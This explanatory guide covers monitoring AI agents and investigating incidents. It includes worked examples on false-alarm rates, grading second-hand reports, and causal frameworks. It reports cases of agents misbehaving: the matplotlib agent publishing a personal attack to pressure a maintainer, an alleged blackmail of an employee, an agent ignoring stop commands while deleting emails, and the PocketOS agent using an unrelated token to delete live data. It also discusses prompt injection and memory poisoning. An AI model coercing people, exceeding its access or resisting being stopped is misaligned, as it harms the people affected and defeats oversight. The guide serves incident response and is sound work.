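| Have a second monitor check the alarms, catching 95% and passing 2% of the false ones | 3.6 of 4 | 20 | Under 2 hours |

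Making the monitor stricter is the easiest change, but the company would miss about 14 threats a year instead of two or three. Watching only messages to outsiders would miss no additional threats if all four threats went to outsiders, but it would miss a threat to a member of staff. Adding a second monitor has the best calculated results, but the calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two AI models may well overlook the same politely worded threat.

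I would combine the last two for most large deployers, but the choice depends on who could get hurt.

 

A threat to a customer does more damage than a delay, so a company that can't decide whether to hold flagged messages should hold them until someone has read them. A false alarm then makes a customer wait a few hours.

The problem is smaller for a small business. The wholesaler's agent does 50,000 runs a year, or about 4,200 a month, so the original monitor would produce about 21 false alarms a month, which the clerk could read in under two hours.

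A company should test its monitor by planting invented threats, polite ones as well as crude ones, and counting how many it flags. Reading runs at random won't show how good the monitor is, because with four threats in 200,000 runs, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including one. If the monitor catches 95 out of 100 planted threats, the true rate for threats of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. Testing the false-flag rate takes many more runs. The monitor would have to process about 30,000 harmless runs without a flag before the company could be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%.

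### What Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents has found

Anthropic reports that its monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures appear in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card.

Even these low rates can produce incidents, because an agent produces many completions. If each of the wholesaler's 50,000 runs had ten completions, the same rates would allow up to 50 cases a year in which the agent got round a restriction, and one unauthorised transfer. These figures aren't a forecast, because the wholesaler's agent does different work. The rates also exclude anything the monitoring missed, and the notes list no category for threats.

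A risk report by Anthropic lists several kinds of monitoring: automatic review of its coding agent's logs, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, informal observation by staff and a way for outside users to report problems. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), testers attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system. Anthropic corrected the document to make this clear. If a supplier says that it has tested its monitoring, a deployer should ask whether it tested the full system or only part of it.

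Anthropic's search for past break-ins missed a case when it covered only the transcripts that seemed to involve internet access. SecurityWeek reports that this scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A wider scan of 481 million found the fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The narrow search was far more efficient, finding one incident per 47,000 transcripts, but a deployer that watches only its riskiest runs should occasionally search the others too.

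Logs that nobody reads can help a later investigation, but they won't alert anyone to a threat. Anthropic had the transcripts all along. The earliest of the first three incidents still went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

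### Who reads the alarms and how fast

Every alarm needs a named person to read it and a deputy to cover holidays. Under the industry guide, an "incident commander" has final responsibility for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and the legal department is consulted first. That may suit a bank, but at the wholesaler the manager and the clerk should each be able to pause the accounts agent without asking anyone, because an unnecessary pause only delays some reminders.

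The time limit should depend on what can still go wrong. A sensible set of limits for a small business would be:

- The software holds a message with a possible threat, or one to an unknown recipient, until someone has read it.
- If a possible threat has already gone out, someone reads it within an hour during the working day. At other times, the software pauses the agent until morning.
- Someone reads complaints about an agent's messages, and alarms about money or deleted data, on the same day.
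- Other departures from the baseline can wait for a weekly review, unless they are still going on.

People can't be the only safeguard. Participants in a NIST workshop described by MeriTalk warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than anyone can respond. An agent could write to every customer in the database before the clerk has opened the first alarm, so the mail tool should also have a fixed hourly limit. The Vanguard USA adds that the American practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages. For the wholesaler, this means that the agent stops sending mail whenever its monitor stops working, since the absence of alarms might otherwise only mean that the monitor had crashed.

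### Staff privacy and cost

An agent log also records information about the people who use the agent. It contains the clerk's instructions, the hours she works and anything personal she types, such as a request to help word a note about sick leave. It holds customers' information too, including the café owner's explanation of why she can't pay.

The National Law Review article advises companies to work out before an incident happens how they will preserve agent records while meeting their duties on privacy and data minimisation. Data minimisation means keeping no more personal information than the purpose requires. Rules on monitoring staff differ between countries, so the wholesaler should check which ones apply to it before turning on logging.

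The wholesaler, like almost any business, should tell staff what it logs, who can read the logs and for how long. It should let those people open only the runs that the monitor flags or that someone complains about, and record each time they do. It should also promise not to use the logs to judge the clerk's speed or manners. If staff believe the logs are there to watch them, some will move their work to private agents that the business can't see.

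A more precise monitor protects privacy as well as saving time, because it raises fewer false alarms. In the large company's case, these would leave someone reading roughly 1,000 harmless runs a month, many of which contain a colleague's words.

Reading the logs is likely to be the main cost. Suppose the large company pays its reader £30 an hour and uses a monitoring model that costs £0.50 per million tokens. Suppose also that each run produces 100 kilobytes of log and the model reads 10,000 tokens of it. The model would then cost £1,000 a month and the reader £2,500, while the month's logs would take up only 20 gigabytes. These prices and sizes are invented, and a more capable model could cost several times as much. It might still save money overall if it cut false alarms to 20 a month, because the reader would then cost only £50.

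The wholesaler can start with much less. It could give the agent a separate account and a mail tool that accepts only known addresses, keep a log that the agent can't change, and put a phone number in the footer of each reminder. This would take a few days' work and little money.

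## How to judge a vague report of a threat

Suppose the café owner tells a friend about the email instead of complaining to the wholesaler. The friend tells a neighbour, who rings the local traders' association a week later to say that an AI has blackmailed a café. This is a vague report, meaning a claim about an agent's behaviour that lacks the log, the set-up or a first-hand witness. The caseworker who takes the call has to decide whether to warn other members, ring the wholesaler or drop the matter.

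### From a story to a list of questions

The caseworker should first write down the claim in the neighbour's own words, with the date and the neighbour's name. "Blackmail" is the neighbour's description and may not match anything in the email. If the caseworker writes "agent threatened customer over a debt", the note contains three claims that nobody has made.

The caseworker next needs to know how many people passed the story on before it reached the person telling it, and what that person gains if others believe it. A witness who received the message or saw it on the screen may still have it. A colleague may only have seen the aftermath. An investor or a seller of security software may hear of incidents that companies keep quiet, but also profits when businesses are afraid. A journalist may have checked the story or only repeated it, and the article should make clear which.

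The café owner owes money and would benefit if the reminder looked improper, while the wholesaler would benefit if it looked routine. Their interests are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on either of them, but not a reason to disbelieve them. Several reports can also come from one person, so the caseworker should trace each one to its origin before counting it.

Then the caseworker asks for the missing facts. A fact is worth asking for if the possible explanations predict different answers. In most cases this order works well:

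1. **The exact message.** The original email is much better than a screenshot or a summary, because it shows the wording and carries technical details about which server sent it.
2. **The date and the business that ran the agent.** With these, the business can find the right run and save its log before the usual deletion date.
3. **The full exchange.** A threat means something different if the user had just asked the agent to draft one.
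4. **The agent's instructions.** These include the system prompt, the user's task and any files the agent reads at the start of a session.
5. **What followed.** A real threat often leaves other traces, such as a call to the supplier, a police report or a change to the agent's permissions.
6. **The product and the model.** These help a developer look for similar cases, but they do little to show whether this one happened.

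Some sources can't share a message because of a confidentiality agreement, so refusing to hand over an email is only weak evidence against a story. These sources may still be able to show a copy with the names removed, or put the caseworker in touch with someone who saw the original. It is stronger evidence against the story if a source won't say which month the incident happened or what kind of work the agent did, since in most cases neither fact would identify anyone.

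### Seven explanations for one story

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the threat without instructions | A full log that contains the threat and no request for it | A request in any text the model received |
| The deployer or user asked for the threat | A prompt that demands pressure, or a person's approval of the draft | Attempts by that person to stop the agent before the message went out |
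| The system prompt set an aggressive role | A combative persona, and milder hostility in other runs | Neutral instructions and polite messages elsewhere |
| Prompt injection | Odd instructions in an email or page that the agent had just read, and a threat that benefits a stranger | No outside text in the run before the threat |
| A person posed as the agent | A human sign-in at the time, or knowledge that no tool could have supplied | Matching model outputs and tool calls in the log |
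| The reader mistook a warning for a threat | Standard wording that the business approved and may act on | Harm unrelated to the business in hand, such as exposing an affair |
| Someone garbled or invented the story | Details that change between tellings, or a close match with a well-known test | The original message, from someone who doesn't depend on the first teller |

These explanations can overlap. A system prompt may give the agent an aggressive manner without instructing it to make any particular threat, and the agent may then go further than the prompt's writer expected. Asking how a reasonable new employee would have read the instructions helps here too.

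People posing as agents are a problem where an AI's strange behaviour attracts an audience. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a large amount of human activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. In an accounts department the motive would be different, since a clerk who has sent a nasty email might prefer to blame an AI agent.

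### How much one piece of evidence should change the verdict

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why a transcript is so valuable but still isn't enough. The possible explanations fall into three groups. In the first, the agent made the threat without being told to. In the second, a person supplied the threat by asking for it, setting the agent's role, injecting it or writing it themselves. In the third, someone misread a warning or invented the story.

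| | Uninstructed | Instructed or injected | Misread or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Chance of getting such a transcript | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the transcript | 28% | 65% | 7% |
| Chance of logs with no instruction | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the logs | 78% | 10% | 12% |

The caseworker multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. For the transcript, this gives 0.045, 0.105 and 0.012, which add up to 0.162. The caseworker then divides each number by the total to get the new probabilities. The probability of an uninstructed threat rises to 0.045/0.162, or about 28%.

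The figure in the second column is 0.3 because people who asked for a threat have a reason to withhold the transcript. The 0.02 is based on the assumption that a misread or invented threat seldom produces a transcript with plainly threatening words. The transcript therefore makes invention unlikely, but it also makes a person's involvement the most likely explanation. A newspaper that ran the headline "AI blackmails customer" on this evidence would probably be wrong about the cause.

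The deployer then searches the system prompt, the user's messages and the incoming mail, and finds no instruction to threaten anyone. The search would probably have found an instruction if someone had given one, so the second explanation, that the agent was told to make the threat, falls to 10%. The third, that the transcript was forged, rises slightly, because a forger wouldn't need to instruct the agent. If the log also contained the agent's own output, and the threat was in it, forgery would become much less likely.

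The result depends on the starting figures. If they are 1%, 36% and 63%, the same evidence puts the probability of an uninstructed threat at only 41%. The 0.02 also matters a great deal. A screenshot from an anonymous account with a large audience is easy to fake and tempting to post, so 0.2 might be fairer. With 0.2, the transcript alone would put the probability of an uninstructed threat at 17% and of a misread or invented one at 44%.

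Articles that repeat the story add almost no evidence, however many there are, because they are about as likely to appear whether the story is true or false.

### Grading the claim and wording the verdict

The caseworker should give two grades, one for the event and one for its cause, because the evidence for them usually differs. Four grades are enough:

| Grade | Evidence | Suitable wording for the event |
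|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | No message and no first-hand witness | "A member has heard that an agent threatened a café. Nobody has produced the message." |
| Plausible | A specific first-hand account, or a copy that someone could have altered | "A café owner reports that she received this threat." |
| Supported | The original message, or two first-hand sources that don't rely on each other | "An email from the wholesaler's accounts address threatened a customer." |
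| Established | The original message, and independent records that match it | "The wholesaler's agent sent this threat." |

The same grades work for the cause, although it often has to be graded "unknown" at first. A verdict should name the source of each claim and the evidence that would change the verdict. It should use "confirmed" only if someone other than the original source has checked the story against evidence, and it should say who checked and what evidence they used.

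### The investor's blackmail story

In January 2026, Barmak Meftah, a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, told TechCrunch's podcast *Equity* about an agent that had blackmailed an employee. The business news site Inc. Russia, which relayed TechCrunch's report, calls the incident a real case. In Meftah's account, the employee had tried to stop the agent from doing something, and the agent then searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board of directors. He said that, from the agent's point of view, it was protecting the user and the company.

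Inc. Russia's account doesn't say how Meftah knew about the case, and nothing in it suggests that he saw the exchange. He also had a financial interest in the subject, because his firm had invested in WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring how staff use AI and blocking attacks. *WitnessAI nabs $58M to secure enterprise AI* (Axios, 2026) covered the company's new funding on 13 January, the same week the blackmail story appeared. Meftah could have had good information, since an investor in security companies may well hear of incidents that those companies' customers hide, but the story also gave businesses a reason to buy WitnessAI's product.

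Inc. Russia leaves out every item on the caseworker's list. It gives no date, company, product or model. It doesn't quote the threat or the agent's instructions, or say whether the employee gave in or what happened to the agent afterwards.

The story also closely resembles Anthropic's blackmail test, which ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes for accountants. The main difference is that the executive in the test planned to shut the agent down, while Meftah's employee only wanted to stop a particular action. The test makes such a story conceivable, but it was famous by January 2026, so someone could easily have retold it as an event at a real company. The event may also have happened in a company's own security test, which an investor could sincerely describe as a real case.

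Retellings made the story sound more certain without adding evidence. On 20 January, AI Agent Store's *AI Agent News Today* (2026) credited Witness AI with "uncovering a shocking threat" and described the blackmail as "a real incident", which presented an investor's anecdote as the company's discovery. CryptoRank wrote that Meftah had "confirmed" the incident, but he had told the story himself, so this wasn't independent confirmation. CryptoRank also said the agent's task was "optimizing workflow", which Inc. Russia's version didn't mention. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, published the same text as CryptoRank. Someone who searched for the story would find four or five pages and might mistake them for independent sources.

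No employee, company or supplier appears to have publicly backed the story in the nine months since. None of the 49 AI Incident Database titles sorted earlier matches it, though a company would have good reason to keep such an event secret. The event is therefore unsupported and its cause unknown. A fair summary would be: "An investor in an AI security company said in January 2026 that an agent had blackmailed an employee. He is the only known source, and the published accounts don't identify the company or the agent." A copy of the threat with the names removed, or a statement from the employee, would raise the grade.

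### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The second case began on 10 February 2026, when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, the free plotting library (crabby-rathbun, 2026, copy of the thread). Such a proposal is called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The account belonged to an agent that ran on the OpenClaw software and blogged as "MJ Rathbun". According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the first version replaced all 52 uses of a function across 20 files and failed the project's automatic checks almost at once. A later version changed three files, and the agent claimed it made the operation 36% faster.

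Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It also commented on the closed request, linking to the post and accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) quotes the comment in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

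According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the same blog, the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and used this to accuse him of hypocrisy. A section headed "Counterattack" covers the post and the comment. The listed next steps were to see whether he "doubles down" and to consider appealing to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. This largely settles a question left open earlier. The agent had already harmed Shambaugh's reputation and was still pressing for a different decision on its code, so the case counts as coercion without a prior threat. It was not blackmail, because nobody offered to take the post down in return for anything.

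#### What the public traces show

The best evidence comes from GitHub's timestamps, which the person running the agent didn't control. Shambaugh analysed them in a post available through the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, and an apology followed within the same period.

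This is strong evidence that no person carried out the attack by hand. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone ordered it, because the agent could have done everything from one short instruction. Willison thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

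The agent's own comments don't resolve this. In one, it claimed that after the attack its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments. It also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised readers not to rely on it.

#### The operator's statement

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch and prove they ran it by posting a unique key from one of its accounts. Someone came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the statement the operator published on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh's next post, also in the AI Incident Database, quotes it at length.

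The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, so the operator's personal data was safe. The agent used several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to blog often and manage its own schedule. The operator usually answered its messages in five to ten words, such as "respond how you want".

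The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reaction, their only reply was that it should act more professionally. In one sentence, as Shambaugh quotes it, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say. That sentence comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but an investigator should ask. The operator's statement also doesn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

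The operator showed that they controlled the agent's blog by publishing on it in mid-February. As a reader on Hacker News pointed out, this also weakened the claim that the agent had acted alone, because a person could have posted there on the night of the attack too.

#### The published instructions

The operator also released SOUL.md, a file that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session to learn what character to adopt. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. It also told the agent, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant or leak private information, and allowed everything else. Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

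The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. A reasonable new employee might read it as permission to argue with a maintainer, but hardly as permission to research the maintainer's past and publish an accusation under his name. So if the file is genuine and complete, the agent attacked without being instructed to, but the file made something like the attack more likely, and a careful operator would have expected trouble.

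The file's history is less clear, because the file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh distinguishes between an operator who wrote a combative file and an agent that gradually made its own file more combative. Misspellings in some lines suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI text. The agent published a nearly matching copy, without the last few lines, but it isn't independent evidence because the operator also had access to the blog where it appeared.

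#### What remains in dispute

Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The low estimate for a human author is easy to defend. Besides the timestamps, he cites how quickly the long posts appeared, their factual mistakes and their typical AI style. The operator's statement has spelling errors and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes.

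The split between 75% and 20% is harder to justify. AI style shows that a model wrote the text but not who asked for it. The evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack is mostly the operator's denial, the agent's unreliable comments and the published file. The apology and the lack of further attacks support this a little, since someone who wanted to cause trouble would probably have continued. But the operator was anonymous, had an obvious reason to deny responsibility and could message the agent throughout. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, which would give an operator a motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to be behind it.

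The most useful records would be the operator's messages to the agent, the earlier versions of SOUL.md and the provider's copy of the run that produced the post, but none of these is public. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the operator and the model as unidentified and keeps "allegedly" in its title. Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026), by contrast, says the agent acted "entirely on its own". It also claims that the agent acted within eight hours of the rejection, apparently because Mint confused the rejection with the start of the 59-hour stretch.

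The event is established, because anyone could read the post and the comment, and GitHub's records match them. The cause is only plausible. A suitable verdict would be: "An AI agent's account published a personal attack on a maintainer on 11 February 2026. The agent probably wrote it without a direct order, but only one person could confirm this, and that person is anonymous and has released no logs."

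### The cost of believing too little or too much

The traders' association could dismiss a woman who has received a real threat, or spread a false story about a wholesaler. No single level of proof guards against both mistakes, because the association's possible actions have very different consequences.

Suppose that phoning the wholesaler to ask it to save its log takes £20 of the caseworker's time and would save the café owner £4,000 if the threat is real. The call is worth making if the probability that the threat is real is above 20/4,000, or 0.5%. A warning to all members that names the wholesaler needs a much higher probability. If it would save members £10,000 if the threat is real and cost the wholesaler £50,000 in orders if it isn't, the association should send it only if the probability is above 50,000/60,000, or about 83%. These figures are also invented.

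The wording of a warning matters as much as the threshold. In the worked example, the probability of a real threat of some kind was about 93% after the transcript, which is enough to warn members that they may receive threatening emails from the wholesaler's address. The probability that the agent had made the threat without being instructed to was only 28%, so the association could send the warning as long as it did not state a cause.

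The person who reports a threat also needs help before anyone knows whether an AI wrote it. The caseworker can tell the café owner not to pay until someone has checked the invoice, ask her to keep the email, and go to the police with her if she feels in danger.

People who speak up can suffer for it even when they have good evidence. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that Shambaugh sacrificed a great deal of privacy by coming forward, and The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. He was unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Someone who didn't realise the author was an AI might have feared that an obsessive stranger would physically attack them.

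False details can hurt a real victim too. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article on the matplotlib case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this in a brief statement, but its retraction notice said the story "did not meet our standards", which some readers took to mean the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction, so that readers could tell the invented quotations from the facts.

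## Investigating an incident when the records are available

The wholesaler can check the café owner's story against the agent log, while the traders' association can only judge it from outside. Suppose the wholesaler's manager first hears of the landlord email on a Tuesday morning, when the café owner rings to complain. The agent is still running, with the same instructions and the same access to the mailbox and customer database as when it wrote to her. The manager should stop the agent before trying to find out why it sent the email.

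### The first hours

AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned online playbook, ranks what to protect: people, then data that nobody can restore, then money, then reputation. It is a sensible ranking, whoever wrote it. For the wholesaler, it leads to these steps:

1. **Note the time and the caller's words.** Later deadlines may run from this moment.
2. **Protect the person threatened.** A member of staff, not the agent, gives the café owner the caseworker's advice about the payment, the email and the police. The manager searches the sent mail before assuring her that nobody has written to her landlord.
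3. **Pause the agent**, along with any other that has the same model and system prompt.
4. **Withdraw its credentials**, meaning the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems.
5. **Copy the evidence** before anyone repairs the agent or asks it to explain itself.

If two people are available, one can ring the café owner while the other pauses the agent.

In the sixth of their ten practices, the American agencies recommend stopping unwanted activity by automatically shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent accessed, according to National Law Review. The practice also covers hidden ways for the activity to resume, such as code that restarts the agent. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop said switching off one computer may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services.

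Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises businesses to list every account and key an agent uses before anything goes wrong. They should also work out what they can isolate without disrupting their own operations, and what harm could result from doing nothing. Pausing the accounts agent causes little disruption, but a company whose agent shares a key with its booking system might be unable to take bookings if it revoked that key.

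### Why an order to stop may fail

Summer Yue, a director at Meta, noticed the problem while an OpenClaw agent was emptying her inbox. According to the OECD's entry, the agent ignored her commands and deleted hundreds of emails. Her repeated attempts to stop it remotely failed, and she had to intervene physically.

A message telling an agent to stop is only more text for the model. The program may not pass it on until the current step ends, and the model may still output another deletion. A control outside the agent doesn't depend on the model's output. For example, if someone withdraws the agent's access at the mail service, the service will refuse the next deletion. A deployer should set up such a control in advance and practise using it, preferably from a phone.

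Even a good stop button can be too slow. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database took nine seconds, so only a safeguard already in place could have prevented the loss.

### Stopping fast and preserving state

Shutting a program down can destroy evidence, including text it hasn't saved, actions waiting in a queue and temporary files. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials and then suspending the program instead of ending it. A suspended program does nothing, but its working memory stays intact, so investigators can copy it.

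That order is risky because an agent that loses its password in the middle of a run could search for another one and use it to delete data, as the PocketOS agent did after a problem with a credential. If the wholesaler can suspend the agent within seconds, it should do that first and revoke the credentials straight afterwards. It should also disable the agent's account rather than delete it, because deleting an account can erase the records attached to it.

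The conflict is less severe for the wholesaler than for a company that trains its own models. At every step the program sends the model the full history of the run, so most of what matters already exists as text that someone can save. A developer may have much more to preserve. In Practice 5, as National Law Review summarises it, the agencies recommend preserving the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), intermediate copies from training, the environment the agent worked in, network logs and rejected tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. A business that rents its model can't copy the weights, but it can record the exact version and ask the developer to keep that version available.

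If the agent is still harming someone and suspending it doesn't work, the manager should cut the power. The investigation may then end without a firm finding, but that is better than letting the agent threaten more customers.

### Copying and checking the evidence

Investigators should first copy the evidence that will disappear soonest. AI Investigations starts with the live session and the program's memory, then moves on to local files, the provider's logs, the tools' records and finally anything the agent left in the outside world. According to the playbook, deleted email may remain in the trash for only about 30 days, and a provider may keep its logs no longer than that.

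*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. The wholesaler should therefore write to the developer and the software firm on the first day, give them the run number and ask them to keep everything connected with it.

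The investigator should then calculate a hash of each copied file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Recording the hash, who made the copy and when lets others check later that the file hasn't changed. A hash can't show that the original log was accurate, so the investigator should also compare the log with those of the systems that received the agent's actions, as TechRadar's article recommends.

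The times in two sets of records may not match. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of describing an incident that involves several systems. Suppose the mail server recorded the reminder as sent at 10:02, and the approval system recorded the clerk's approval at 10:04. Either the agent sent the email before the clerk approved it or one of the clocks is wrong. The investigator can find out which by comparing the two systems' times for other emails that day.

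Practice 5 also recommends that people verify the key facts and that an AI model from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A second model from the same family might make the same mistakes or be too lenient. The wholesaler can use a model to find the relevant parts of a long log, but a person should read the original lines behind every statement in the finding.

National Law Review adds that the American practices don't discuss legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises having a lawyer direct an investigation where appropriate. The business should decide beforehand when to do this, so that nobody waits for a lawyer before pausing the agent.

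### Eleven places to look for a cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from accident investigation. Aviation investigators, for example, examine the pilot's mistake as well as the supervision and company decisions that came before it. The framework sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors are problems in how the agent was built, and they stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent processed its inputs.

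The table applies the framework to the café owner's email:

| Factor | Possible cause of the email | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| **System:** training data and feedback | People who rated the model's answers preferred harsh payment demands | The developer's training documents and change log |
| **System:** learning method | An update meant to make the model persistent also made it hostile | The change log, and access to the earlier version |
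| **System:** system prompt | The instructions said to spell out every consequence | The version in force that day |
| **System:** scaffolding, the software around the model | The program cut off the end of the café owner's reply | Logs and code for each part of the program |
| **Contextual:** task | The clerk asked for all debts to be settled by noon | The clerk's messages |
| **Contextual:** tools | The invoice look-up failed, or the mail tool accepted any text | Tool versions, permissions, errors and results |
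| **Contextual:** information | The database named the landlord as a billing contact, or an email contained an injection | Every outside text the model received |
| **Cognitive:** observation | The agent overlooked her message that she had paid | The model's inputs, written reasoning and outputs |
| **Cognitive:** understanding | It treated her message as an excuse | The same |
| **Cognitive:** decision-making | It threatened her instead of passing on the dispute | The same |
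| **Cognitive:** action execution | It drafted a note for a colleague but sent it to her | The same, with the mail server's record |

Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The label is still useful because each error needs a different remedy. If the agent overlooked the payment message, the wholesaler might change how the program presents incoming mail, but that won't help if the message was in plain view and the agent threatened her anyway.

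Several factors usually combine to cause an incident, and different parties control them. In a prompt injection, the malicious email is a contextual factor and the software's failure to filter it is a system factor. The wholesaler can block the sender, but the software firm has to repair the filter. Ezell and colleagues class the system prompt as a system factor because, in their account, the developer writes it. In this incident the wholesaler or its software firm wrote the prompt, so either could correct it that afternoon.

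Causes in training are the hardest to establish. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. A deployer without those records should report that a cause in training is possible and leave it to the developer to investigate.

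Investigators can use the framework to generate explanations to test, but it includes no method for weighing them. Testing them also depends heavily on the records, as in Ezell and colleagues' own example of EchoLeak, a weakness that let a malicious email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information, they could identify a missing filter and a hidden instruction, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instruction for a user's or recognised it and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to find out.

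### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They add three kinds of record to Ezell and colleagues' list: what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks and permissions passed from one system to another, and how several agents were connected and what they sent each other.

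Investigators need the agent's memory records because the cause of an incident may lie in an earlier run. Suppose a stranger's email in January leads the accounts agent to save a note that café owners respond only to pressure through their landlords. In August, the agent reads the note and sends the threat. An investigator who examines only the August run will find no suspicious email and may conclude that the agent acted without instructions. The log therefore has to link each saved note to the run that produced it.

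Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds slowly. A business that deletes full logs after six months would have lost the January email by August. It should keep a record of each memory entry's origin for as long as the agent can read that entry.

Delegation can mislead an investigator in a similar way. If the accounts agent passes overdue cases to a second agent, the second agent's log may contain an instruction to threaten the café owner. The investigator still has to find out who or what prompted the first agent to give that instruction.

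The experts would also record the actual and the potential level of autonomy. For example, the wholesaler's settings might let the agent send email without approval, even though the clerk approved each message in this run. The agent could then send email unchecked on the clerk's day off.

Pustozerova and colleagues deal with attacks rather than agents that misbehave unprompted, though they say their description of the agent could serve for both. The experts contributed in their own fields and didn't necessarily endorse the whole paper, so it isn't a consensus. It is also a proposal, and some of its demands conflict. Recreating an incident requires as complete a copy as possible, but privacy law and trade secrets may limit what a company can hand over. Evidence for a court must also meet rules that a technical team may not know.

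### PocketOS, step by step

The PocketOS case shows how far the framework can go with public records. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in a long post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, is a copy). The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In Crane's account:

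1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. For this it needed a token, or digital key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The same token also allowed every other operation on Railway's interface for programs, including deletion.
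4. The agent sent one request. Railway's interface asked for no confirmation, and the volume held the live customer data.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The next morning, people came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

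#### How much data PocketOS lost

Crane wrote that the latest backup he could restore was three months old, and that after 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover more. Abdelwahab later wrote on Railway's blog that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway told Live Science that it keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own backups.

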